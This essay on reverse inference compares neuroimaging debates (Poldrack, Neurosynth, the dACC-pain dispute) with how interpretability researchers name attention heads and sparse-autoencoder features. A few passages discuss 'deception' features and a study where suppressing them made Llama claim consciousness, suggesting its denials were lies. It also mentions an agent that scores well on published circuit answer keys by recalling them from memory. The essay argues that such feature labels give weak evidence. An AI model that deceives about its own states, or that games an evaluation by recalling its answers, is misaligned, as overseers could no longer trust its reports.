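# Reverse inference in naming the mechanisms of neural networks

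## How parts of a neural network get their names

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Training produces these parts without anyone designing them, by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Researchers then look for components whose behaviour they can make sense of, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the network's activations. They usually give such a component a name, and the name usually describes a function, as in "previous-token head", "name mover head" or "deception feature".

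Researchers name a component based on a pattern they observed, called its signature. This can be the texts that activate the component, the words it attends to, or the change in the output when they disturb it. They have to infer the component's function from its signature. Neuroscientists do the same when they infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. They call this reverse inference, and they have argued for two decades about when it is sound.

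### What a transformer computes

Language models such as GPT-2 and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. Each layer then adds to these vectors. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step for one token as

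new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

and the running vector goes by the name of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back in. Since everything enters by addition, the final vector is a sum, and one can ask how much any single term contributed to it.

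An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. At each position it computes a weight for every token up to that point, and the weights add up to one. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. The head then takes information from the attended positions, in proportion to the weights, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two steps are separable. The query and key matrices (QK) determine where the head attends, and the output and value matrices (OV) determine what it passes on. A head named from a picture of its attention weights is therefore named from evidence about only half of what it does.

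The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the result through a nonlinear function. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the token's probability, so a token whose logit is *d* higher than another's is *e*^*d* times as probable.

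### Directions and learned features

Individual neurons are hard to name because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction instead of a neuron. An activation vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among those numbers, and the concept is present to the degree that the vector extends in that direction. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis.

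Researchers find the directions by training a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of non-negative numbers. Its decoder multiplies each number by a corresponding direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and activity in the list, and the second penalty pushes most of the list to zero. Each entry, with its direction, is an SAE feature.

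Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and is named after it.

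Nobody can label 34 million features by hand, so language models now write most of the labels. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Researchers collect the text fragments that most activate a component, show them to a model, and ask for a phrase that covers them, such as "legal clauses". A second model can then grade the phrase by trying to predict the component's activity from it alone. When Bills and colleagues did this in 2023 for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 labels, or roughly one in three hundred, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The score measures only how well a label fits the component's activity.

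### One circuit and its seven classes of head

The best-known names in the field came from slower work by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with twelve layers of twelve heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

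A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 heads carry out something like this procedure. Researchers call such a set of connected components a circuit. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven classes.

| Class | Behaviour in the example sentence | What the name rests on |
|---|---|---|
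| Previous Token Heads | At "went", pass on information about the "John" just before it | Attention to the preceding token |
| Duplicate Token Heads | At the second "John", attend to the first | Attention pattern |
| Induction Heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" | Attention pattern known from earlier work, and tests on repeated random tokens |
| S-Inhibition Heads | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and lower the Name Movers' attention to "John" | Effect on other heads |
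| Name Mover Heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Effect on the logits, attention pattern, copying test |
| Negative Name Mover Heads (later researchers renamed them) | At the final "to", attend to names and lower their logits | Effect on the logits, reversed copying test |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Take over name moving when the Name Movers are gone | Change in behaviour after the removal of other heads |

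The evidence is fullest for the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues began with an intervention they call path patching. For each sentence, they built a partner with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the natural answer. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output from the partner sentence, and let the replacement affect the logits only directly, not through other heads. If the head had been supplying information that favours "Mary" over "John", the gap between the two logits should shrink. It shrank a great deal for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

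At this point the researchers knew that the three heads mattered but little about how. They looked at the attention weights and found that the heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, so they hypothesised that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to. They named the heads after this hypothesis, although the copying part was still a guess.

They then tested whether the three heads copy names. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix as though the head attended only to that position, and converted the result to logits. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence because the hypothesis could easily have failed the test, and because the test covered names in general, whether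 or not they were the right answer. It doesn't show what the three heads do in text that has nothing to do with names.

Wang and colleagues named other classes of heads on less evidence. They named the Duplicate Token Heads for attending from the second occurrence of a name to the first. They confirmed this attention pattern on sequences of random tokens, but for lack of time they did not check whether the QK matrix detects repeats or whether the OV matrix copies positions. A reader who meets "Duplicate Token Head" and "Name Mover Head" side by side in a later paper cannot tell from the names that the first was based on less evidence.

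### What a name can assert

A functional name can imply three claims about a component. An *activation claim* is about what makes the component active. An *effect claim* is about what its activity changes later in the network. A *role claim* is about the operation that links the component's input to its effect. "Name Mover" implies all three: the head attends to a name, and the logit of that name rises because the head copies the name.

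Sharkey and colleagues write in their review of the field that a description of a component can give the cause of its activation, its effects, or preferably both. The two can differ a lot. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war when amplified. Someone might therefore label it "business competition" from the activating text or "war" from its effect. Together, the two labels suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would suggest alone.

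Such mismatches are apparently not rare. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 6,800 features from two of Google's Gemma-2 models and gave each an input score and an output score. Both scores use the list of tokens that rank highest when the feature's direction is multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on that list, and the output score measures how far amplifying the feature promotes tokens from the list. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature was active on the word "primary" (input score 0.82, output score almost zero), and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another, whose top-ranked tokens were all forms of "hair", had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent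 sentences about a girl's hair. A feature with a low input score can still have an intelligible trigger, but the trigger and the top-ranked tokens are different words, so a label based on one misleads about the other.

Knowing both a component's trigger and its effect still does not establish its role. Wang and colleagues named the four S-Inhibition Heads for their effect on the Name Movers, which attended more to the first "John" when these heads were patched. But a head could produce that effect by passing on either which name to avoid or where that name appears in the sentence. Either signal would have the same result in ordinary IOI sentences, so Wang and colleagues constructed sentences in which the two disagreed. Both mattered, position more than the name.

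Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general principle in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. An intervention can establish that a component is causally relevant, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. Researchers therefore have to state the operation they think the component performs and look for predictions on which the accounts differ.

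Most published labels for features are not backed by evidence for a role claim. For the features they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues set out to establish that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active (an activation claim) and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour (an effect claim). These claims are enough for many purposes, but they don't justify treating the label as a role claim.

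### Reverse inference and its costs

Reverse inference is the conclusion that a function is engaged because a component associated with that function is active. In 2011 an op-ed in the *New York Times* reported activity in the insular cortex of iPhone users, noted that this region is associated with love and compassion, and concluded that people literally love their phones. Poldrack, who had analysed the general problem in 2006, replied in *NYT Letter to the Editor* (2011) that the evidence does not show this. Yarkoni (2011), in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, quotes his reason: the anterior insula is active in nearly a third of all imaging studies, so its activity is weak evidence for love or anything else in particular. The same mistake is easy to make with the induction heads of the IOI circuit. Elhage and colleagues had found heads that continue repeated text.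 For example, when "Mr D" recurs after an earlier "Mr D urs ley", the head attends to "urs" and raises its logit. In the IOI sentence, heads with the same attention pattern attend from the second "John" to "went", so anyone judging by the pattern alone will conclude that their function is to predict "went" again. Wang and colleagues found that in this circuit the heads' output instead signals the position of the first "John".

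Two of the heads passed the standard tests for induction on repeated random tokens, so the name describes something they can do. But it does not describe what they contribute to this task, as Wang and colleagues say plainly. People who later use a name seldom repeat such caveats. Sharkey and colleagues hold that descriptions of components are hypotheses until someone validates them, and that mistaking them for conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field.

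Once a name is in use, other work builds on it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, briefly introduces name-mover heads as responsible for getting the right answer and S-inhibition heads as responsible for suppressing the wrong one. This is normal scientific practice and is harmless if the names are right.

A wrong name matters more when published names are used to grade new work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an AI agent work out the functions of components in six published circuits and graded it against the published descriptions. They judged some of the agent's descriptions to be more accurate than the published ones, but the grading counted these as errors. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the IOI heads by layer and number, with their functions, before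 running any experiments. If a published name is wrong, an agent that repeats it from memory would therefore score higher than one that finds the correct function by experiment. Agents are also starting to name components themselves. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), they propose a role for each component, test it, and then assign a tag from a fixed list.

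An argument can depend entirely on a feature's name. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an experiment on SAE features of Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty". The model affirmed in nearly all trials that it was conscious when these features were suppressed, and mostly denied it when they were amplified. This result implies that the denials are lies only if the features make the model deceptive, and a feature could get the same label by being active on stories about liars. The experimenters looked for further evidence and found that the same features also changed the model's accuracy on a benchmark of factual questions. This supports an effect on truthfulness but does not establish that the features perform deception. Templeton and colleagues had warned against inferring deception from such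 features when they reported features for lying in Claude, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

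## Reverse inference in brain imaging and its arithmetic

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) coarsely measures activity in different parts of the brain while a person does a task. Experimenters usually compare two conditions, such as reading words and looking at meaningless shapes, and map where the signal differs. This shows which regions become more active during a given mental process, such as reading. Reverse inference goes the other way, inferring the mental process from the activity.

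Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), found an "epidemic" of such reasoning in the discussion sections of imaging papers, his own included. It has three steps:

1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when process X was presumably at work.
3. Therefore task A engages process X.

In one of his examples, experimenters compared rats' brain activity while they suckled pups with their brain activity under cocaine. The striatum, which other studies had linked to reward, was more active during suckling, so the experimenters concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

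This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes grass wet, but wet grass does not prove that it rained, because someone may have left a sprinkler on. The three steps would be valid only if region Z were active when process X is at work and at no other time. Few regions come close to that. Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quotes a 2007 newspaper article which reported that pictures of the politician Fred Thompson raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". That region also contains Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language.

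Poldrack wanted to know how much evidence reverse inference provides, and did not propose to ban it. Scientists rarely have deductive proofs, and a deductively invalid argument can still supply evidence.

### Bayes' rule and Broca's area

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a process X after one has seen activity in region Z:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability one gave to X before looking at the scan. P(Z | X) is how often the region is active when the process is at work, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active otherwise. Poldrack illustrates the rule with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and it never rains without clouds. Then it is always cloudy when it rains, but it rains on only two-thirds of cloudy days (0.2 / 0.3). Reverse inference needs P(X | Z), which corresponds to the chance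 of rain given clouds, but a standard imaging experiment yields P(Z | X).

The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability of X divided by the probability of not-X:

odds after = odds before × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The last ratio is the Bayes factor. It measures selectivity, and it does not depend on the prior.

Poldrack took the numbers for the formula from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted the comparisons that reported activity inside a cube 20 mm wide in the left inferior frontal gyrus. He placed the cube at a point in Broca's area that an earlier study had found active in two kinds of language task.

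| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Dividing 19.1% by 8.5% gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If a task was equally likely to involve language or not, seeing activity in this region, the most famous language region of the brain, raises the probability that it did from 0.5 to 0.69. This is weak evidence by a common convention, which treats a factor between 1 and 3 as weak, between 3 and 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong.

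In the same counts, the region was active in 199 comparisons unrelated to language and 166 related to it. With the database's share of language studies, 27%, as the prior, activation raises the probability that a comparison is related to language only to 45%. Inactivity is hardly informative, because the region was inactive in 81% of language comparisons and 92% of the others. This gives a Bayes factor of 0.88, which lowers a prior of 0.5 to 0.47.

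The factor also depends on the size of the region. Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of different widths around the same point, and the factor was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. A smaller region is less likely to include tissue that does different things. Researchers who write "Broca's area" often mean an anatomical region about as big as a 28 mm cube, so many published inferences probably rest on even weaker evidence than his main example.

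Experimenters have some control over the prior, though not over how selective a region is. They can choose a task that is likely to engage the process, or collect behavioural evidence that the task engaged it. Poldrack's example of such evidence comes from a 2001 study in which Greene and colleagues scanned people thinking about moral dilemmas. Dilemmas like whether to push a man off a footbridge to save several others produced more activity in areas then associated with emotion than less personal dilemmas did. People also took longer to answer when they judged the push appropriate, which Greene and colleagues took as a sign of emotional conflict. For Poldrack, the response times make the reverse inference more credible, to the degree that one accepts this interpretation of them.

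Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that Greene and colleagues decided in advance which dilemmas were emotional and which answers went against emotion, then interpreted both the scans and the response times accordingly. The scans distinguished types of dilemma but did not show that people who approved of the push used different regions from people who refused. Behavioural evidence can raise a prior, but it adds much less when its interpretation depends on the hypothesis it is supposed to support.

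### Who decides what counts as language?

To fill in a table like Poldrack's, someone must first decide which experiments engaged the process. BrainMap's coders had only broad headings for this. Under "cognition" they could choose among attention, language, memory, music, reasoning and a few more, with subdivisions such as syntax and working memory. Theories in cognitive psychology are far more specific, and so are most of the reverse inferences that people want to draw. Poldrack therefore called for a cognitive ontology, a detailed, agreed list of mental processes and the relations among them, which a consortium would develop as biologists had developed the Gene Ontology.

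Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, compare psychology with molecular biology. Molecular biologists who find a protein under two names can look up its accession number in a database and see that it is the same protein. Psychologists have nothing comparable. More than 1,800 papers mention a "working memory task" in the title or abstract, and the phrase assumes that the task isolates one particular process. Other researchers have seriously questioned whether the N-back, a popular task of this sort, measures working memory.

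This problem differs from low selectivity, and more data will not solve it. If the category "language" mixes five processes, a larger database gives a more precise estimate of how often the mixture, rather than any one process, activates a region.

### Defences and refinements

Some researchers concluded from this that every reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an imaging study that itself relies on such inferences, calls that view overly pessimistic, and a fair number of philosophers and neuroscientists agree. Some of their proposals change what one does with the conclusion of a reverse inference, while others change what one compares its conclusion with, which experiments one counts, or the direction of the inference.

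The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the name abduction to reasoning from a fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when a doctor infers strep throat from fever and white spots on the tonsils. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, treat reverse inference as a case of abduction. They distinguish a strong use, in which one accepts the best available explanation as justified, from a weak use, in which one only picks it as worth testing. Poldrack's arithmetic is no objection to the weak use, since a hypothesis with a probability of 20% may well be the most sensible one to test next. Poldrack wrote in 2011, in a passage that Calzavarini and Cevolani quote, that reverse inference "can be a very useful strategy" for generating hypotheses. Wang and colleagues made this weak use of reverse inference when they guessed from attention patterns that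 three heads of GPT-2 Small copy names, and then tested the guess by checking what the heads' matrices do to names.

An old objection to the strong use is that the best explanation on a list may still be a bad one if the right explanation is missing, and researchers can list only what they have thought of. Calzavarini and Cevolani do not think this rules out strong inferences altogether, but it does mean that an explanation is only ever the best of those considered.

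Edouard Machery's 2014 proposal makes that question explicit. He drops the prior and compares two named processes by the ratio of P(Z | X) to P(Z | Y). Suppose that a region is active in 60% of fear tasks, 60% of surprise tasks and 10% of arithmetic tasks. The region is not selective for fear, but if the only question is whether people were afraid or doing arithmetic, its activity favours fear by six to one. Researchers often need to compare two theories of one task in this way, and the ratio lets them do so without estimating how common fear is. But it does not show whether either process occurred, since it would be just as high if everyone in the scanner had been surprised instead.

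Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan in 2013, and Florian Hutzler in 2014, objected to the pool of experiments in Poldrack's count. Poldrack had already noted that the prior depends on the task. His critics proposed to condition every probability in the formula on the task, including the two activation rates. Poldrack and Yarkoni accept that claims of this limited form may be feasible, for instance that a certain pattern of activity during a reading task implies the decoding of letters. If the participants are reading, it may not matter that the same pattern also occurs in tasks with music or faces. Poldrack and Yarkoni show the danger with an example from behaviour. When people respond more slowly in a memory task with more items to remember, it is natural to attribute the delay to memory load, but nobody would do so when people respond more slowly because the pictures on a screen are smaller.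 The observation is the same in both cases, and its interpretation depends on the task. An inference that is sound for one task therefore doesn't justify the same inference for another, and a name such as "language area" omits the task on which the inference depends.

### Forward inference

Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, published alongside Poldrack's article, describes a way to compare two theories without asking what a brain region does. The theories must disagree about whether two conditions differ in some mental process. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, this counts in favour of the theory that they differ in that process, whichever regions are involved.

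His example is recognition memory. People sometimes remember the occasion on which they saw a word and sometimes just know that they have seen it. Single-process theories explain both with one quantity, the strength of the memory, while dual-process theories posit recollection and familiarity as separate processes. Henson and colleagues scanned people while they made "remember" and "know" judgements. A region in the posterior cingulate cortex was more active for "remember" judgements, and one in the right frontal lobe was more active for "know" judgements.

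A single process could also produce a crossover like this if it excited the first region, inhibited the second, and changed in strength between conditions. Henson therefore also requires that both regions change in the same direction relative to a third, baseline condition. Here, both were more active than for new words. The argument still assumes that, within an experiment, the same process does not move from one region to another when the condition changes.

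A defender of the single-process view could reply that people who merely "know" a word are less certain and check their memory more carefully. In a second experiment, participants rated their confidence. The right frontal region was most active for unconfident answers, whether people called the word old or new. A theory with a single memory strength plus a checking step now fitted the data. The difference between the conditions had been real, but it could be explained by more than the theory it seemed to support.

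Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, puts this into Bayesian form. The probability of theory 1 given the results is

P(results | T₁) P(T₁) / [P(results | T₁) P(T₁) + P(results | T₂) P(T₂) + … + P(results | Tₙ) P(Tₙ)]

Henson's forward inference is the case with only two theories. A theory that no one has proposed contributes nothing to the denominator, so the listed theories look more probable than they should. Heit also points out that many popular predictions are not forward inferences. For example, researchers have tested whether reasoning relies on mental pictures by looking for activity in the right hemisphere. But the theory of mental models does not clearly imply activity there, and its supporters would be unlikely to give it up if the left hemisphere were active instead.

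### Decoding at scale

The other response to Poldrack was to collect more data and measure selectivity properly. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, a database compiled automatically from published papers. A program extracts the coordinates of reported activity from each paper, along with the terms that occur more than about once per thousand words. For any place in the brain and any term, such as "pain", Neurosynth compares how often papers that use the term report activity there with how often other papers do. It then applies Bayes' rule to both rates, by default with a prior of 0.5 for every term.

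The words in a paper are a poor proxy for the mental processes of its participants. One alternative is to train a classifier on the brain images themselves and test whether it can identify the process in new images. Classifiers do this very well for narrow choices, such as which of several pictures a person is looking at, but *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reports little evidence that they generalize to other laboratories and experimental designs.

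Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) addressed that weakness in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*. They pooled 30 studies with 837 participants and 196 experimental conditions, labeled each condition with terms from an ontology, and trained classifiers to predict the terms from brain activity. In each of 100 rounds, they held out three whole studies and tested the classifiers on those, so the classifiers could not succeed by relying on quirks of the experiments they were trained on. The classifiers could identify terms in tasks they had never been trained on.

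A classifier trained to tell "right hand" from everything else sees mostly tasks without hands as negative examples, so it learns to detect hands and labels left-hand tasks "right hand" too. This bears on any attempt to name a component by what it detects. Varoquaux and colleagues dealt with this problem in brain imaging by first training classifiers on close alternatives, left against right and faces against places, and then combining the results.

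This is the best evidence that reverse inference can work when researchers build it with care. But most of the terms on the list describe what participants saw, heard or did, such as faces, digits, a human voice or a movement of the left foot. "Calculation" and "language" are about the closest to mental processes, because the studies overlapped too little in higher cognition to support more. The success doesn't yet extend to the processes people most want to infer, such as conflict or deceit.

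### Is the anterior cingulate "selective for pain"?

A 2015 dispute about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) involved these questions. The dACC lies near the midline of the brain, and researchers had credited it with a role in executive control, conflict detection, emotion, pain and the registering of salient events, among other things. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that the confusion about its function came from relying on the wrong direction of inference. They used Neurosynth, which by then covered 10,903 studies, to run both forward and reverse inferences.

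All 21 terms they tried produced some activity in the dACC, but when they inferred the process from activity in the region, only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" had broad support. At eight points spaced along the region, the association with "pain" was significant at seven, with "conflict" at one, and with "executive" and "salience" at none. They also offered an explanation for the region's reputation for doing everything. Papers that use the label "dACC" report activity most strongly in the supplementary motor area just above it, so some of the functions attributed to the dACC may belong to that area.

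Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, rejected the conclusion within days. His first objection, in *Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015), was to the statistic. Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared z-scores, which measure how surprising the data would be if term and region were unrelated. With thousands of studies, even a slight association can produce a large z-score. A z-score of 12 is very strong evidence that some association exists, but it doesn't show whether activity means pain in 5% or 95% of cases.

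The probability of a term given brain activity also depends on the term's base rate. About 3.5% of the studies in the database use the word "pain", 16% use "memory" and 18% use "motor". With a prior of 50%, the probability of pain given activity in the dACC can be 85%, according to Yarkoni, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7. With a prior of 3.5%, the same Bayes factor gives a probability of 17%, and in most of the dACC the probability is no higher than 10%. "Motor" has lower z-scores than "pain" in most of the region but a higher probability throughout it, because there are so many motor studies. Of these terms, "motor" is therefore the best guess given activity in the dACC.

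Lieberman and Eisenberger were aware of base rates. They wrote that a figure of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance of pain, and they defended the even prior as a way to stop common terms from swamping rare ones. Yarkoni and his colleagues had chosen that default for much the same reason. He concedes that 3.5% is not the true prior either, because it reflects what scientists choose to study, and pain could be ten times as common in life. An even prior is reasonable for seeing which terms the activity favours, but it can't support a conclusion about what a person in the scanner is feeling. The default is still in use, for example in *Characterizing functional modules in the human thalamus*, a later study that also sets the prior at 0.5.

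Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, checked the claim in *Pain in the ACC?* without relying on word counts. They took one of the seven points reported as selective for pain, found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it, and classified the first 240 by hand from their titles and abstracts. Of these, 12% were about pain and half were about some form of cognition. They add that single-cell recordings show that only a small minority of dACC neurons are related to pain, and that the search for one word to describe some 550 million neurons starts from a mistaken premise.

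The dispute was partly about the word "selective". Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had used it in a weak sense, to mean that pain is a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other terms of interest (executive control, conflict and salience). Yarkoni answered that in this sense a region can be selective for almost anything. Fear, reward and autonomic control are also associated with the dACC in Neurosynth, so an author who prefers fear could call the region selective for fear by leaving pain out of the comparison. He proposed that a claim of selectivity should require a robust association with the function, negligible associations with all readily available alternatives, and an honest effort to include the major candidates from the literature. Lieberman and Eisenberger responded that fear and autonomic reactions belong with pain in one family of distress-related functions.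 That may be true, but the region would then be selective for the whole family, and their title names only pain.

Part of their result still holds on Machery's comparative reading. Activity in much of the dACC seems to favour pain over executive control, conflict and salience, and a paper that claimed only this would have been hard to attack. The trouble was that the label left out the comparison and so sounded absolute.

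### The same arithmetic for a network component

Interpretability researchers can apply the same formula to a feature. In an invented example, a feature is active on 90% of texts that contain deception and on 6% of other texts. Its Bayes factor is 15, which counts as strong evidence and is much higher than the Bayes factor for Broca's area. If 1% of the texts a model processes contain deception, then 100 out of 10,000 texts are deceptive. The feature is active on 90 of those and on 594 of the other 9,900, so 90 of the 684 texts that activate it, or 13%, are deceptive.

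| Share of deceptive texts | Probability of deception when the feature is active |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |

The first row shows the result of testing the feature on a balanced set of honest and deceptive texts, and it has the same flaw as Neurosynth's default prior. If only 1% of texts are deceptive, the feature would have to be active on fewer than 1% of honest texts for its activation to indicate even odds of deception.

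Network researchers have several large advantages over neuroscientists. They can run a model over any corpus and record every unit on every token, so they don't have to rely on the coordinates that others chose to publish. They can measure each feature's own activation, with no need to choose a cube of tissue. Measuring activation rates for hundreds of categories takes little more work than measuring the rate for one, so it is hard to justify a comparison with only three hand-picked alternatives. Researchers can also count base rates instead of guessing them, but the counts hold only for the corpus they came from. Deception is presumably more common in crime novels than in technical manuals, so inferring deception from the same feature deserves a different degree of trust in each.

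The column headings in the count must also name the right event. In the example, the event was that the text contains deception, which is different from the model deceiving someone. To estimate a Bayes factor for the model deceiving someone, researchers would need a set of cases in which the model is known to be deceiving and a similar set in which it is known not to be. If they have no independent way to assemble these sets, they cannot estimate the Bayes factor.

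Complete recording also does not provide the list of candidate functions. Suppose that 500 of the 594 non-deceptive texts that activated the feature are about harmless secrets, such as surprise parties and sealed bids. "Information withheld from someone" then covers 590 of the 684 active texts, or 86%. The Bayes factor of 15 for deception is still correct, but a person who had not thought to count secrets could not have found the better label from that calculation. Interpretability has no agreed ontology of the functions that a network might perform. When a language model writes the labels, the only candidates are the phrases it generates, and a component may well do something that none of them describes.

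## Localising functions in brains and in language models

A reverse inference starts from an association between a place and a function. Neuroscientists establish these associations by comparing brain activity between tasks and by studying the effects of damage. Researchers have recently applied the same methods to language models, and some have named a set of units the model's "language network". Each method depends on an assumption that can be false, and the failures found in brain research have counterparts in networks.

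### Subtracting one task from another

In the usual comparison of two conditions, which neuroscientists call subtraction, the two tasks should differ in only one mental process. Klein describes a well-known case in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. In 2000, Cohen and colleagues compared people's brain activity when they viewed words and when they viewed checkerboards. Part of the left fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was more active for words, and the researchers took its function to be identifying the visual form of words.

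This conclusion holds only if the tasks differ in nothing else. It also requires pure insertion, which means that adding the process leaves the other processes unchanged. Besides differing from checkerboards in form, words have sounds and meanings, and people may pay more attention to them.

A functional localiser subtracts the brain's response in one condition from its response in another to find the same region in different people, since the region's exact position varies from brain to brain. To find the human language network, Fedorenko and colleagues had each person read sentences and lists of non-words, and selected the places that responded more to sentences. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that this comparison excludes areas needed for seeing print because both conditions engage them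 equally. The selection shows only that a place responds more to sentences than to non-words. Whether the selected places should be called a "language network" depends on how they respond to other tasks, in new data.

Selectivity needs to be measured on new data because choosing the neurons that score highest in one dataset overstates how selective they are. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, searched language models for the single neurons most selective for particular concepts. In one representative model, the selected neurons separated their concept from other material by about six standard deviations in the data used for the search, but by only about two in new data.

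### One place, many functions

Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out in 2005 that Cohen's word area is also active when people name pictures, name patches of colour or read braille. Michael Anderson showed in *Neural reuse* (2010) that such overlap is common. He reviewed 1,469 subtraction experiments from eleven domains, such as vision, emotion and reasoning, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven domains. To explain this, he proposed that brains keep putting existing circuits to new uses, so that a region can take part in many functions by working with different combinations of other regions.

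Price and Friston proposed giving such regions more abstract names. All the tasks that activate the word area seem to link perception with movement, so they called its function "sensorimotor integration". Klein objects that nearly all of the cortex does this at some level of abstraction. The name does not explain why reading activates this region rather than another, and it is hard to think of a theory of reading it could rule out. He compares the region to the pistons of a diesel truck with an engine brake. The pistons normally burn fuel to drive the truck, but when the brake is on they compress air to slow it down. A description general enough to cover both cases, such as "they speed the truck up, slow it down or keep it steady", would also apply to everything else under the hood.

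Klein prefers several specific names, each tied to a context. This is close to the proposal to condition reverse inferences on the task, but by "context" he means the network of regions working together. Experimenters usually have to guess from the tasks whether two experiments engage the same network, and they can guess wrong. Lenartowicz and colleagues compared the brain patterns for four supposed components of cognitive control. Response selection, response inhibition and working memory had fairly distinct patterns, but task switching was much harder to tell apart from the others. Klein takes this as some reason to drop task switching from the list of functions.

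The induction heads of GPT-2 Small fit Klein's account well. They continue repeated text in one context and signal the position of a name in another, so "induction" is a correct name for them only when the context is specified.

### Lesions and double dissociation

Activity in a region could be a by-product of a process elsewhere, so damage gives better evidence that the region matters. If a lesion impairs one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It could also occur because the impaired task is harder, so that any damage would affect it first.
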